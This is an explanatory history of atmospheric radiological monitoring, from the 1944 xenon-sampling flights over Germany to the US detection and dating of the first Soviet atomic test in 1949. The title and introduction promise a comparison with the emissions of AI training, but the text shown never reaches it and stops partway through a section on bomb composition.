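# Airborne fission-product sampling and krypton-85 monitoring of Soviet nuclear activity, and whether AI training has comparable emissions

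## What traces does a nuclear weapons programme put into the air?

Atmospheric nuclear monitoring means collecting dust and gas from the air to learn about another country's reactors, plutonium factories and bomb tests. The United States first tried it over Germany in 1944. In September 1949 American aircraft picked up dust from the first Soviet atomic bomb, and from the 1950s the United States and Britain measured a radioactive gas, krypton-85, to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. Both methods worked because making plutonium or exploding an atomic bomb always creates radioactive atoms, and some of them escape into the air. This history also bears on whether the months of computation that produce an AI model give off anything as hard to hide.

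### Fission and what it leaves behind

A reactor and an atomic bomb run on the same reaction. A neutron, one of the particles that make up the core of an atom, strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium-235, and the nucleus splits. This is fission. It releases energy, two or three fresh neutrons and a pair of lighter atoms, which physicists call fission products. The fresh neutrons can split more nuclei, so the reaction can keep itself going, at a controlled rate in a reactor and almost instantaneously in a bomb. (The number in a name like uranium-235 counts the particles in the nucleus. Versions of one element with different numbers are its isotopes. They behave alike chemically, but one may be stable and another fiercely radioactive.)

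Nuclei do not all split in the same way, so fission leaves a mixture of caesium, strontium, iodine, ruthenium, the gases krypton and xenon, and many other elements. The mixture weighs little. About one kilogram of uranium-235 fissioned over Hiroshima and about one kilogram of plutonium over Nagasaki, according to Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985).

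Most fission products are unstable and decay into other atoms, giving off radiation. The half-life of a substance is the time in which half its atoms decay. It is a little over five days for xenon-133 and about 10.8 years for krypton-85. Physicists measure a sample's activity in becquerels (Bq), or decays per second. A terabecquerel (TBq) is a million million becquerels. For a given number of atoms, a shorter half-life means more decays each second. Seven and a half grams of krypton-85 have an activity of 110 TBq, while two grams of iodine-129, which has a half-life of about 16 million years, have an activity of only 13 million Bq. Instruments of the period counted decays, so detection depended far more on a sample's activity than on its mass.

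### From uranium to separated plutonium

Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction but which a plutonium programme turns into bomb material. In a reactor, uranium-238 nuclei absorb some of the neutrons released by splitting uranium-235. They become uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. According to Scientific American, a reactor makes about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium-235 it fissions. Plutonium left in the reactor too long absorbs more neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes, which weapon designers find less desirable, so operators making bomb material take the fuel out early.

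At that point the plutonium is still scattered through intensely radioactive fuel. After a cooling period, workers reprocess the fuel by chopping up the rods, dissolving the pieces in nitric acid and extracting the uranium and plutonium with an organic solvent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats eight kilograms of plutonium, which it calls a significant quantity, as enough for a first bomb. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, estimates that even a small plant able to handle 50 tonnes of power-reactor fuel a year could separate a significant quantity in about a week.

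Chopping and dissolving the fuel also releases the gases inside it. The figures below are for fuel containing eight kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, one year after it left a Magnox reactor (a British gas-cooled type that runs on natural uranium). Schoeppner takes them from a 1999 IAEA study.

| Fission product or other isotope | Mass in the fuel | Activity in the fuel | Activity released to the air |
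|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85 | 7.5 g | 110 TBq | 110 TBq |
| Tritium | 0.01 g | 4.3 TBq | 1.3 TBq |
| Caesium-137 | 310 g | 1,000 TBq | 3 million Bq |
| Ruthenium-106 | 14 g | 1,800 TBq | 1.8 million Bq |
| Iodine-129 | 2 g | 13 million Bq | 1 million Bq |
| Strontium-90 | 180 g | 890 TBq | 0.8 million Bq |

The fuel holds about nine times as much caesium-137 as krypton-85, measured by activity, yet the plant releases tens of millions of times more krypton than caesium. Filters stop the caesium, but krypton is a noble gas, which hardly reacts with anything, so it passes through the equipment that catches the other elements. Rain does not wash it out of the air either.

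Xenon is also a noble gas, but it is missing from the table because its half-life is so short. A year is about seventy half-lives of xenon-133, which leaves practically none of it, while krypton-85 loses only about 6 per cent in the same time. Even four weeks of cooling removes more than 97 per cent of the xenon-133. Xenon in the air is therefore a sign of recent activity, either a reactor that is running and leaking or a plant that dissolves fuel within weeks of its removal from the reactor.

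### A burst of dust and a steady release of gas

A bomb exploded in the open air releases all its fission products unfiltered, both solids and gases, along with any bomb material that did not split. Much of this condenses into fine radioactive dust. The isotopes in the dust formed at the same instant but decay at different rates, so analysts can use their proportions to work out when the bomb exploded. The leftover bomb material shows what the bomb was made of. In 1949, American analysts concluded from such debris that the Soviet bomb had used plutonium and had exploded in the last days of August (Burr 2009, drawing on declassified files).

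The debris can be sampled only for a short time, though. Winds in the middle latitudes carry air round the globe in a few weeks, thinning the cloud as it travels, while rain and gravity bring the dust down. Somebody has to be sampling already when the cloud passes. However good the sample, nobody can work out from the dust of one test how many more bombs its makers could build.

Reprocessing releases krypton-85 for as long as a country is separating plutonium, but not always at a steady rate. Schoeppner notes that a small improvised plant might vent krypton several times a day or once in several days, depending on when its workers cut up fuel, and that a continuous release is a fair approximation only for larger plants. Over months and years the difference hardly matters, because krypton-85 accumulates in the atmosphere, and an observer who missed every individual release can still measure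 the total. Since krypton-85 forms in the fuel roughly in proportion to the plutonium, that total indicates how much bomb material a country has made, but not whether it has a working bomb.

Most of a weapons programme's krypton-85 comes from making the material for bombs, and explosions add only a little. At the rate given above, producing eight kilograms of plutonium requires the fission of about nine kilograms of uranium-235, whereas only one kilogram of material fissioned in the Nagasaki explosion.

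Both reactors and nuclear explosions release xenon, but the mixture of isotopes helps tell them apart. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours, so most of it decays before a reactor's gases leak out. According to *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes*, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 after an underground explosion may be ten thousand times the ratio in a reactor release. The paper also describes the emissions of nuclear power stations as mostly continuous. When a test is underground, rock traps the dust. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* attributes the modern interest in xenon to the fact that noble gases are more likely than particles to reach the air after an underground or underwater test.

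### The search for German reactors

The first people to look for these traces were trying to find a German reactor. American scientists began to fear in 1942 that Germany would build an atomic bomb before they did, and in the summer of 1943 the government put General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), in charge of investigating. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of this intelligence effort, quotes Groves's belief that the Germans' best prospect was plutonium, which had to be made in a reactor, because it needed less industry, equipment and time than any other route.

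In September 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, proposed testing rivers for radioactivity some miles downstream of any suspicious plant. This required someone to collect the water, and the Manhattan Project did not yet have agents on the ground in Germany.

Groves gave the same problem to Luis Alvarez, a physicist who had arrived that autumn at the project's Chicago laboratory, where he operated a reactor. Dorling (2016) writes in *Atomic Spies in Southern Skies* that Alvarez had settled on xenon-133 by late 1943. The gas suited the task because fission produces it in quantity and the air does not remove it. Its half-life is just over five days, so about two-fifths of it remains after a week, which leaves time for an aircraft to collect some and a laboratory to measure it. It also decays too fast to build up, so old xenon would not be confused with new.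 Alvarez designed instruments that aircraft could carry over enemy territory to collect air for testing, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Luis Alvarez and the Manhattan Project* (2016).

American aircraft made the flights low over Germany, starting in the middle of that year. None of the flights found xenon. Dorling counts this as the first American attempt to monitor a foreign power's activities by radiological means.

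A positive result would have been close to proof, because Europe had no other working reactors and so almost no background signal from other sources. A negative result was much weaker evidence, because it counted only against a large reactor that had been running and leaking upwind of the aircraft in the previous few weeks. The wind might have taken the gas elsewhere, or the reactor might have been shut down for a month. A small experimental reactor might have made too little xenon to detect, or the operators might have kept the fuel sealed until the xenon had decayed.

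A country can also make material for a bomb without producing xenon, by concentrating uranium-235 from natural uranium instead of running a reactor. The absence of xenon over Germany therefore could not have ruled out a bomb programme there. The Americans worried about this route at the time, and Houghton reports Oppenheimer's warning that the Germans might have found a cheap way of separating uranium isotopes in a "kitchen sink".

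Groves's officers were not inclined to find a lack of evidence reassuring. They had collected very little about the German uranium project and attributed this to German secrecy. German physicists were still openly publishing on subjects that American censors had banned, which in hindsight looks like a strong hint that nobody in Berlin thought the work important, but American intelligence took it for a trick. The same reasoning could have led them to dismiss an air sample that showed nothing. According to Houghton, the doubt lifted only later in 1944, when the Manhattan Project's own intelligence team found evidence that the German programme was far behind.

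The negative result was correct. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article for the CIA's internal journal, wrote that the German scientists ended the war just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, which means they had never had a working reactor. But the samples would probably have been just as empty if the Germans had run a first experimental reactor at very low power in 1944.

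### Why spies could not do the job

Western agencies had even less information about the Soviet programme. Lowenhaupt describes how American and British intelligence tried to follow it through German scientists the Russians had recruited in 1945 and 1946, mostly by intercepting their letters home. This worked fairly well until early 1947, when four German scientists who had been to the Soviet Union for job interviews defected to the West. The Russians then had censors check every letter, and all the letters carried the same Moscow post-box number as a return address. Soviet security also hindered attempts to get agents inside.

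The agencies did get some indirect evidence. The best was a shipping document for three freight cars of calcium metal, sent from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany to a post box in Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Factories can use calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal, and the Russians had ordered 30 tons of it a month from Bitterfeld, enough to make 60 tons of uranium. The document proved that Elektrostal was producing uranium metal in quantity, which meant that the Russians were at least trying to build a large plutonium reactor somewhere. It could not show whether the reactor was running or how much plutonium it had produced. In 1951, two years after the first Soviet bomb, British analysts placed one group of German scientists within 20 miles of Kyshtym, the site of the reactor that made the bomb's plutonium, by matching the weather in the scientists' letters to Soviet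 weather charts.

Soviet secrecy only partly explains why American intelligence misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Houghton argues that historians overemphasise it, and that the United States had dismantled much of its wartime atomic intelligence organisation, left collection scattered among several agencies and filled the gaps with guesses based on American and German experience. Burr finds that the CIA's estimating office failed to consider the Bitterfeld calcium, which the agency's own clandestine branch had uncovered. Through 1948 and 1949 the official estimates gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The estimating office repeated that date in a paper of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, when American laboratories were already analysing its dust.

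## How was a system to detect distant atomic tests built before any Soviet test?

The aircraft that picked up Soviet bomb dust in September 1949 were flying for a programme that American officials had argued about for three years. In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the Central Intelligence Group (the CIA's predecessor), wrote to Groves to propose a continuous watch on the atmosphere for signs of foreign atomic tests. Groves replied at the end of December that the idea was practicable but the instruments and procedures needed work, and he wanted a military agency to run it. This early history comes from *The Detection of Joe 1* by Northrup and Rock, who both worked on the programme. Joe 1 was the American name for the first Soviet test. In March 1947 Vandenberg asked the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the new civilian agency in charge of American atomic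 weapons, to help form a committee of specialists.

*How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (Invention & Technology, 2006) gives most of the credit to Lewis Strauss, a former banker who sat on the AEC. In April 1947 Strauss wrote that monitoring radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to learn of another country's test. Vandenberg had written to Groves seven months earlier, so the dates do not quite support crediting Strauss. But Strauss was good at getting people to act. He told James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, that nobody was watching for Soviet tests, which Forrestal did not believe until he had made a few phone calls. Strauss added that if the services refused the job, the AEC would have to ask Congress for aircraft and pilots, and Congress would find out that nobody had been monitoring.

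The committee finished its plan in June 1947. Under the plan, described in the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), sound detectors and seismographs (instruments that record earth tremors) would give the time and place of any large explosion. Chemical analysis of debris from the air or sea would then show whether it had been atomic. The full network would take about two years to build.

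Air sampling could start at once, and the committee had good reason to begin before more bombs were tested. Analysts can recognise bomb debris only if they know how much radioactivity the air normally contains, and each further test might change that level. There was also a chance that an early flight would detect a Soviet test.

David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, called a two-year wait unacceptable. On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later they became the independent US Air Force. Eisenhower told them to use existing people and equipment as far as possible. Northrup and Rock point out that his order provided no money and no priority over other work.

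### The trial at Eniwetok

The Air Force needed atomic explosions to practise detecting, and the United States planned to set off three in the spring of 1948, in the Sandstone tests of new bomb designs at Eniwetok Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Vannevar Bush, who had headed the government's wartime research office, wanted the tests postponed if the Air Force could not be ready to use them, according to minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1947).

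Oppenheimer doubted that any of it would work and considered the programme "nonsense". In December 1947 an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that the necessary techniques and instruments existed even potentially, which contradicted the June committee. He expected a bomb exploded high in the air to leave particles too few and too small to detect. At a planning meeting in March 1948, participants agreed that only seismographs showed any promise, and only for explosions at ground level.

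Frederick Henriques left that meeting less discouraged. He was the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a young Boston company that made radiation instruments and wanted the Air Force's business. He spent most of the night in his hotel calculating what would happen to the vaporised bomb as it cooled, and concluded that the vapour would condense into particles large enough to collect. Edward Teller, one of the AEC's leading theorists, looked at the calculation the next day and thought it promising.

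The detection trial, codenamed Operation Fitzwilliam, was organized in a hurry, and its planners tried nearly every method they could think of during the three explosions between mid-April and mid-May. The U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) gives the results. Seismographs registered the bombs only within about 500 miles, from waves that had travelled through the sea. Radiation counters on the ground worked to about 600 miles, because too little debris reached the ground beyond that. Sound detectors reached 1,000 to 1,700 miles, but sound alone cannot show that an explosion was atomic.

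Filters could collect debris about a thousand times more dilute than the counters could detect, and chemists could then analyse it. The Air Force concluded that only this kind of analysis could prove that a distant explosion had been atomic.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948), technicians mounted a filter box under the fuselage of a B-29 bomber, in the rear gun turret position, holding two 8-by-18-inch sheets of chemical-warfare filter paper. At cruising speed, about 450 cubic feet of air passed through each sheet every minute, and the paper trapped roughly 85 per cent of debris particles of the sizes collected. Aircraft carrying these filters followed the first bomb's cloud eastward from Eniwetok as far as Tripoli in Libya.

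This was easier than detecting a Soviet test would be, because nobody would announce a Soviet test in advance. Here the U.S. Air Force knew when and where each bomb would go off, and could send its aircraft to where forecasters expected the cloud. It listed that foreknowledge first among the conditions under which filtering had worked, which also included enough aircraft in the right places and a cloud that rose high enough.

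The Sandstone trial also did not test the case that had worried Oppenheimer, a bomb exploded at high altitude with no tower to vaporise. All three Sandstone bombs stood on steel towers about 200 feet high, and the particles on the filters consisted largely of iron, most likely from those towers. Nearly all the particles were tiny spheres, as expected if vapour had condensed into droplets, so Henriques was right about the mechanism.

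Some of the data were also poor. Many of the people handling the filters had little training. Two sheets exposed side by side in the same box sometimes differed tenfold in radioactivity because air flowed unevenly through the device, so the filters could be used to detect debris but only roughly estimate the amount.

### AFOAT-1 and its weather flights

Burr dates the founding of AFOAT-1, the Air Force office that ran the detection programme, to late 1947 in his 2009 account but to August 1948 in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*. The Fitzwilliam papers suggest there is a basis for both dates. On 14 December 1947 the Air Force assigned Major General Albert Hegenberger to organise the programme, and by early 1948 he had a small staff, including Northrup, in an office called AFMSW-1. That office ran the Sandstone trial. Northrup and Rock describe AFOAT-1 as newly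 organised when it began regular surveillance in August 1948. So the organisation dates from the winter of 1947–48 and the name AFOAT-1 from later in 1948.

AFOAT-1 had few people or aircraft of its own and relied on other agencies. The Air Force's weather service flew the sampling missions, and Tracerlab did most of the chemical analysis. The Coast and Geodetic Survey watched its seismographs, while the Army listened for sound waves in the air. The Navy listened underwater and collected rain.

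Winds in the middle latitudes blow mainly from west to east, so air leaving the Soviet Union crosses the North Pacific. Weather observations during Sandstone had helped planners choose a line there where aircraft could intercept this air. The Air Force already had three squadrons of weather-reconnaissance B-29s, or WB-29s, whose routes covered Japan, Alaska and the North Pole. From April 1949, one squadron flew two sampling missions a day from Fairbanks, Alaska. One went to the Pole and back, and the other went to Japan and returned the next day. Other flights extended the coverage south towards Guam and Bermuda. Northrup and Rock estimate that about 1,300 people supported the network directly or indirectly.

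The crews did not know what they were looking for, only that every three hours they had to depressurise the aircraft so that someone could put a fresh sheet of paper in the filter box. At the flow rate measured during Sandstone, a sheet would have filtered about 81,000 cubic feet (2,300 cubic metres) of air in three hours.

After landing, technicians put the paper against a Geiger counter and noted the counts per minute. Natural radioactivity would account for some counts, so AFOAT-1 needed an alert level. After Sandstone it chose 100 counts per minute for aircraft filters and 300 for filters on the ground. The ground figure was presumably higher because the soil gives off radon, a natural radioactive gas whose decay products also stick to filter paper. The Sandstone crews had met this problem when papers exposed over land at 1,000 to 5,000 feet showed radioactivity in places that no bomb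 debris could have reached. Most of this natural activity fades within hours, while a bomb's fission products last much longer, so waiting about four hours before counting usually separated the two. During Sandstone the technicians had counted nearly every paper only once, often too soon.

By the summer of 1949 AFOAT-1 had a better idea of the normal readings from its aircraft filters, and on 1 August it lowered their alert level to 50 counts per minute. The lower level would catch thinner debris but cause more false alerts. On 3 September the first suspicious filter paper measured 85 counts per minute, which was below the old alert level. A second paper from the same aircraft measured 153, so the flight would have raised an alert under either level.

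That alert was number 112. AFOAT-1 had treated each of the previous 111 as a possible Soviet test, then traced it to a volcano, an earthquake (the network included seismographs) or an ordinary fluctuation in background radioactivity. If the count began with regular surveillance in August 1948, there were about two false alerts a week.

Some aircraft had also seemed to detect radioactivity wherever they went. AFOAT-1 eventually worked out that these aircraft had flown close to the explosions at Eniwetok and still carried debris. The Fitzwilliam investigators thought particles had lodged in the metal skin, shaken loose in flight and landed in the filter box at the back.

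Because of the false alerts, Tracerlab's chemists had to examine suspicious filters repeatedly, and they got better at it. An alert level high enough to prevent false alerts might also have been too high to detect a thin cloud thousands of miles from the test site.

### The Navy's rain barrels

The Navy had started before the Air Force, at its research laboratory in Washington. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three of the scientists involved, recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that by the Sandstone tests they had about 75 radiation detectors running, from Panama to the Aleutian Islands. A physicist at the California Institute of Technology kept a 400-pound detector in his attic. Most of the detectors were in the wrong places for the prevailing winds and barely registered the American tests.

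Early in 1948 a detector on the laboratory's roof gave higher readings whenever it rained, because rain washes natural radioactive particles out of the air. This nuisance suggested a better way to collect bomb debris, since rain would wash that out of the air too and a roof could collect it. The problem was getting a few specks of debris out of hundreds of gallons of water.

To collect bomb debris from rainwater, the chemist Luther Lockhart adapted a method from Washington's waterworks, where engineers cleared the reservoir with aluminium sulphate. The chemical forms clumps, called floc, that trap fine particles and sink. In June 1948 Lockhart tried it in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in cisterns, some of it dating from the Sandstone tests. He treated 2,500 gallons and took home five gallons of sludge. The laboratory separated radioactive yttrium and cerium from the sludge,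 in the proportions expected of Sandstone debris. The Navy classified Lockhart's report so highly that for a time he was not allowed to read it.

The design that followed, Project Rainbarrel, used sloping roofs of corrugated aluminium, each 1,000 square feet in area, that drained through clean gutters into a tank. The roofs had to be new because old ones could contaminate the samples. After the chemists scrubbed their own laboratory's roof, the next rain they tested from it was full of fission products from earlier American tests, which had soaked into the roof and were slowly leaching out. Operators used filters and radiation counters beside each tank to decide when to treat the water. By April 1949 the Navy had stations in Washington and at Kodiak, in Alaska, and the samples from Kodiak showed no fission products until September.

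Rain over one roof could bring down debris from a great volume of air, so rainwater samples could be much stronger than those on filter paper. The Air Force objected that the method depended on luck, because it had to rain while debris was passing over a station. An aircraft could search for the cloud. Friedman and colleagues answer that rain always came when they needed it, though this was as much luck as design. In dry weather, the Navy could also wash the Kodiak roof by hand and collect the dust that had settled on it.

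Friedman and colleagues asked for $80,000 to build a Rainbarrel network. They contrast this with the $32 million they say AFOAT-1 wanted for flying filters on B-29s. The comparison is unfair to the Air Force because, according to Northrup and Rock, the request was for $30 million and covered a whole research and development programme, including work on sound detection. The Navy's project was still remarkably cheap for what it produced.

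### Forecasts and the fight over money

AFOAT-1 was asking for these millions to detect a Soviet atomic test that nobody in authority expected soon. The forecasts below come from Friedman and colleagues, Northrup and Rock, and Burr.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1947 | Groves and Oppenheimer | About ten years away |
| Spring 1947 | Naval Intelligence | 1952 at the earliest |
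| 15 December 1947 | CIA, with other agencies | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Roscoe Hillenkoetter, director of the CIA, to President Truman | "Remotely possible" by mid-1950; most probably mid-1953 |
| 13 July 1949 | Several agencies jointly | As in 1948, but not before mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one method of making bomb material |

Even the earliest date in the table, mid-1950, is about ten months after the actual test. One military intelligence chief had complained at the time that the December 1947 forecast's optimism would lull its readers and give them no reason to act. On the first weekend of September 1949, AFOAT-1's staff hesitated to believe that the radioactivity on their filters had come from a bomb, because a chart left in their office from Friday's briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date.

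Strauss helped to arrange a loan from the AEC, out of leftover Manhattan Project funds, to pay for the Sandstone trial, and other agencies advanced the rest. In August 1948 AFOAT-1 submitted a proper budget of $30 million for the 1949 fiscal year and $13.4 million for 1950. It had to go through the Research and Development Board, which reviewed research spending by the armed services. Oppenheimer chaired the board's atomic energy committee.

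The committee agreed to pay for work on collecting debris and for studies of how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. It refused to pay for more work on acoustic detection, which it thought was unlikely to work at long range and gave more ambiguous results than chemical analysis. The Sandstone tests had evidently changed Oppenheimer's mind about debris. In March he had called the chance of collecting any from a thousand miles away "very remote", but a few months later collecting debris was the main work he was willing to fund.

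This decision was reasonable on the evidence available in 1948. Sound detectors had worked at 1,700 miles at best, and they could not tell whether an explosion was atomic. But the original plan had included sound to find out where and when an explosion took place, and debris that has drifted for days gives only an approximate origin. The U.S. Air Force had also suggested that research on how sound travels through the upper atmosphere might make the method reliable, but the committee declined to pay for that research.

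Later events supported AFOAT-1's side of this argument. After the Soviet test, a second look at the Army's sound recordings found weak signals at two stations, which established the test's place and time. Burr reports that in July 1951 another panel of the same board concluded that sound detection was important for locating tests.

AFOAT-1 appealed and lost. The $30 million fell to $12 million, then to $6 million. In March 1949 Vandenberg, by now the Air Force's chief of staff, took the dispute to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The board did not find the resulting guidance specific enough and appointed a panel of consultants to study the matter over the summer. Meanwhile the board's atomic energy committee, under a new chairman, James Conant, told the Air Force that the money would be better spent on other research.

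The forecasts probably made it much harder to get money for detection. If the Soviet Union was most likely to test a bomb in 1953, spending the summer on another study seemed harmless, and funding detection in 1949 looked premature. The 1947 committee had argued for starting early for a reason that did not depend on any forecast, which was that the country needed to learn what normal air looked like before there were more tests. But that argument supported the routine flights, which the board had approved in October 1948, and did not help AFOAT-1 get the rest of its budget.

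In September 1949 the panel recommended cutting back the research programme and setting the 1950 budget $1.7 million below what AFOAT-1 had already committed. By 16 September its recommendations had been forwarded and the board had ordered a stop to further spending. The aircraft had by then been bringing back Soviet debris for almost two weeks, in a secret operation that the panel had evidently not discussed. The board's chairman, Karl Compton, agreed to reverse the order. After the discovery of the Soviet test, the Air Force got the money for a full network of sound, seismic and debris stations.

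## How did air and rain samples prove that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb in August 1949?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, at 7 a.m. local time on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. The wind carried the debris east. On 3 September, a WB-29 on its routine flight from Japan to Alaska passed through some of the debris at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka peninsula. The paper in the plane's filter box gave a reading of 85 counts per minute, above the alert level of 50, and this became Alert 112.

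### From the first filter to the British flights

After 111 false alerts, the reading was not especially exciting. It barely qualified as an alert, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the AEC. The second filter paper from the same aircraft was nearly twice as radioactive, which made it harder to dismiss. AFOAT-1 sent it to Tracerlab's laboratory in California, a three-day journey by ordinary flights.

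Meanwhile, technicians in Alaska kept remeasuring the first filter paper, and the staff in Washington plotted the results. Natural radioactivity would mostly have faded within hours, but the radioactivity on the filter lasted. According to Northrup and Rock, it became increasingly clear over the holiday weekend that the air contained fresh fission products.

The staff could not tell whether the aircraft had met the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud. They arranged extra flights to look for the cloud further east, from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and from California to Alaska on Monday. Before these had finished, routine flights brought back more radioactive filter papers, one with twenty times the count rate of the first. On Tuesday the extra flights and some ground stations also reported radioactivity. At 3:30 a.m. on Wednesday, 7 September, laboratory analysis identified fission products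 in the first samples.

The Air Force then sent up every aircraft it could. Between 3 and 16 September it flew 92 special missions over an area stretching from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The aircraft collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which measured above 1,000 counts per minute.

By Friday 9 September the cloud had crossed North America and was heading over the Atlantic, and the Air Force wanted the British to sample it. But telling them might break the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted what Americans could share even with allies. Northrup and Rock recall that the President gave his approval. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, had no time to settle the legal question and telephoned the British representative, Alexander Longair, at six that evening. Longair spent most of the night at the Pentagon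 exchanging secret teletype messages with London.

British aircraft on special flights found more debris in air passing north of Scotland. Burr notes that Britain had its own sampling programme, but its next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the cloud.

On the same Friday Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent Truman a short memorandum, *Report of Surveilance* (1949). He offered four possible causes for the radioactivity:

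- an atomic explosion in Asia
- a volcano in Asia or in the islands north of Japan
- gases from Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, that had blown west at low altitude and then come back east higher up
- waste, or an explosion, at a Soviet atomic plant

Hillenkoetter thought a volcanic source was quite possible because a volcano had erupted in the northern Japanese islands on 2 September. But volcanoes do not make fresh fission products, and the laboratory had found these two days before his memorandum. Either the news had not reached him or he was being very cautious. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) describes the memorandum as Truman's first sign of the Soviet test.

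### Finding the date

Tracerlab's chemists dissolved the filters and separated the fission products by element so they could count each element's decays separately. They used these counts to work out when each isotope had formed, a date Invention & Technology calls its "radioactive birthday".

If an explosion creates N(0) atoms of an isotope, the number left after a time t is N(0)exp(-λt), where the decay constant λ is 0.693 divided by the isotope's half-life. One isotope is not enough to date the explosion, because the chemist does not know how much of it the filter originally caught, and a weak sample could be either old or small.

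Two isotopes from the same explosion get round this problem. Dividing the amount of one by the amount of the other gives:

R(t) = R(0)exp(-(λ1-λ2)t)

R(t) is the ratio on the day of measurement and R(0) is the ratio just after the explosion. Sample size cancels out of the ratio, so the uneven amounts of debris on the filters did not affect the result. Solving for the age gives t = ln(R(0)/R(t))/(λ1-λ2).

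The half-life of barium-140 is 12.75 days, and that of zirconium-95 is 64 days. Their decay constants are 0.0544 and 0.0108 per day, a difference of about 0.0435, so the ratio of barium-140 to zirconium-95 halves about every 16 days.

If, for simplicity, we assume that the bomb made equal numbers of barium and zirconium atoms, the barium would at first decay five times as often as the zirconium, so R(0), the initial ratio of their decay rates, is 5. A chemist who measures a ratio of 2.7 on 12 September can calculate that about 14 days have passed, which puts the explosion on 29 August. The calculated age would be about 12 days if the measured ratio were 10 per cent too high, and between 16 and 17 days if it were 10 per cent too low.

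The chemist also has to know R(0), which depends on how often fission produces each isotope and differs somewhat between uranium and plutonium. Tracerlab calibrated its methods on material that Los Alamos had irradiated. Because some elements condense earlier than others as the fireball cools, a particle may not contain the isotopes in the proportions the bomb produced. Checking several pairs of isotopes helps expose such errors.

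Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab dated the explosion to midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, only an hour from the true time, but the method was less accurate than this suggests. The ratio of barium to zirconium changes by less than 0.2 per cent in an hour, and nobody could measure or calibrate it that well from a piece of filter paper. Tracerlab's work was good, but such close agreement must have been partly luck. AFOAT-1's report of 19 September gave a more believable range, between 27 and 30 August.

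### Tracing the air back to Asia

Meteorologists traced the air backwards to find where the debris had come from. Starting where an aircraft had collected a sample, they used weather maps to find the wind at that height. They could then estimate where the air had been at the time of the previous map, and repeat the step with the winds there. Samples from different places gave different tracks, and the location of a single explosion had to be consistent with all of them.

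The US Weather Bureau's report, which Burr summarises, traced the samples back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The location was much less certain, because weather observations were sparse along much of the route and small errors in the wind estimates added up. Even over the United States in the early 1950s, the average error in tracks of this kind was about a fifth of the distance travelled. Semipalatinsk is about 5,600 kilometres from the sea east of Kamchatka, so a proportional error would have been more than 1,000 kilometres.

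Uncertainty about the date made this worse, because analysts needed the date to know how far back to trace the air. The debris had covered those 5,600 kilometres in about five days, so an error of one day would move the apparent origin by about another 1,100 kilometres.

The Air Force's conclusion went to a panel of outside scientists under Vannevar Bush, the former head of wartime research. The panel placed the source over Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east. That band runs from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka and includes Semipalatinsk, at about 80 degrees east. It was too wide to locate the test site but good enough to identify the country, since no other country in that part of the world had a serious atomic programme.

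### Bomb or reactor accident?

Fission products in the air meant that nuclei had split somewhere, but they could have come from an accident at a Soviet reactor or from the Hanford plant, as Hillenkoetter had suggested.

The isotope ratios also helped distinguish a bomb from a reactor. Because a bomb's fission products all form at once, every pair of isotopes should give the same date. A reactor makes them for months, so the short-lived isotopes soon decay about as fast as they form, while the longer-lived ones keep accumulating.

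If a reactor has run steadily for a year, and we again assume that fission makes equal numbers of each isotope, the barium-140 and zirconium-95 in its fuel undergo almost the same number of decays per second on the day it stops. The bomb formula would give this fuel an age of about 37 days, or about 50 days if cerium-144, which has a half-life of 285 days, replaced the zirconium. Both ages are wrong, and because they disagree, an analyst can see that the material did not come from a single burst. Waste from a plutonium plant would also give conflicting ages, since it comes from fuel that has spent months in a reactor.

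The Soviet debris passed this test. Hewlett and Duncan report that hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere agreed well in composition and age, and that their wide spread pointed to a single, large fission reaction. A sudden runaway in a new reactor might also have produced fission products of a single age, but it would have had to throw enough of them high into the air for aircraft to find them from Japan to Scotland.

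Bush's panel considered several other explanations and thought most of them technically unlikely. According to Northrup and Rock, the panel added that the explanations still consistent with the evidence required enough plutonium to have made a bomb. So even if the panel had been wrong about the explosion, the Soviet Union would have had the plutonium for a bomb, which was the hardest part to get.

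### What was in the bomb

Plutonium and uranium-235 split into somewhat different mixtures of fission products. Plutonium produces about ten times as much ruthenium-106, for example, and chemists found ruthenium in the samples. The dust also contains plutonium that did not split.

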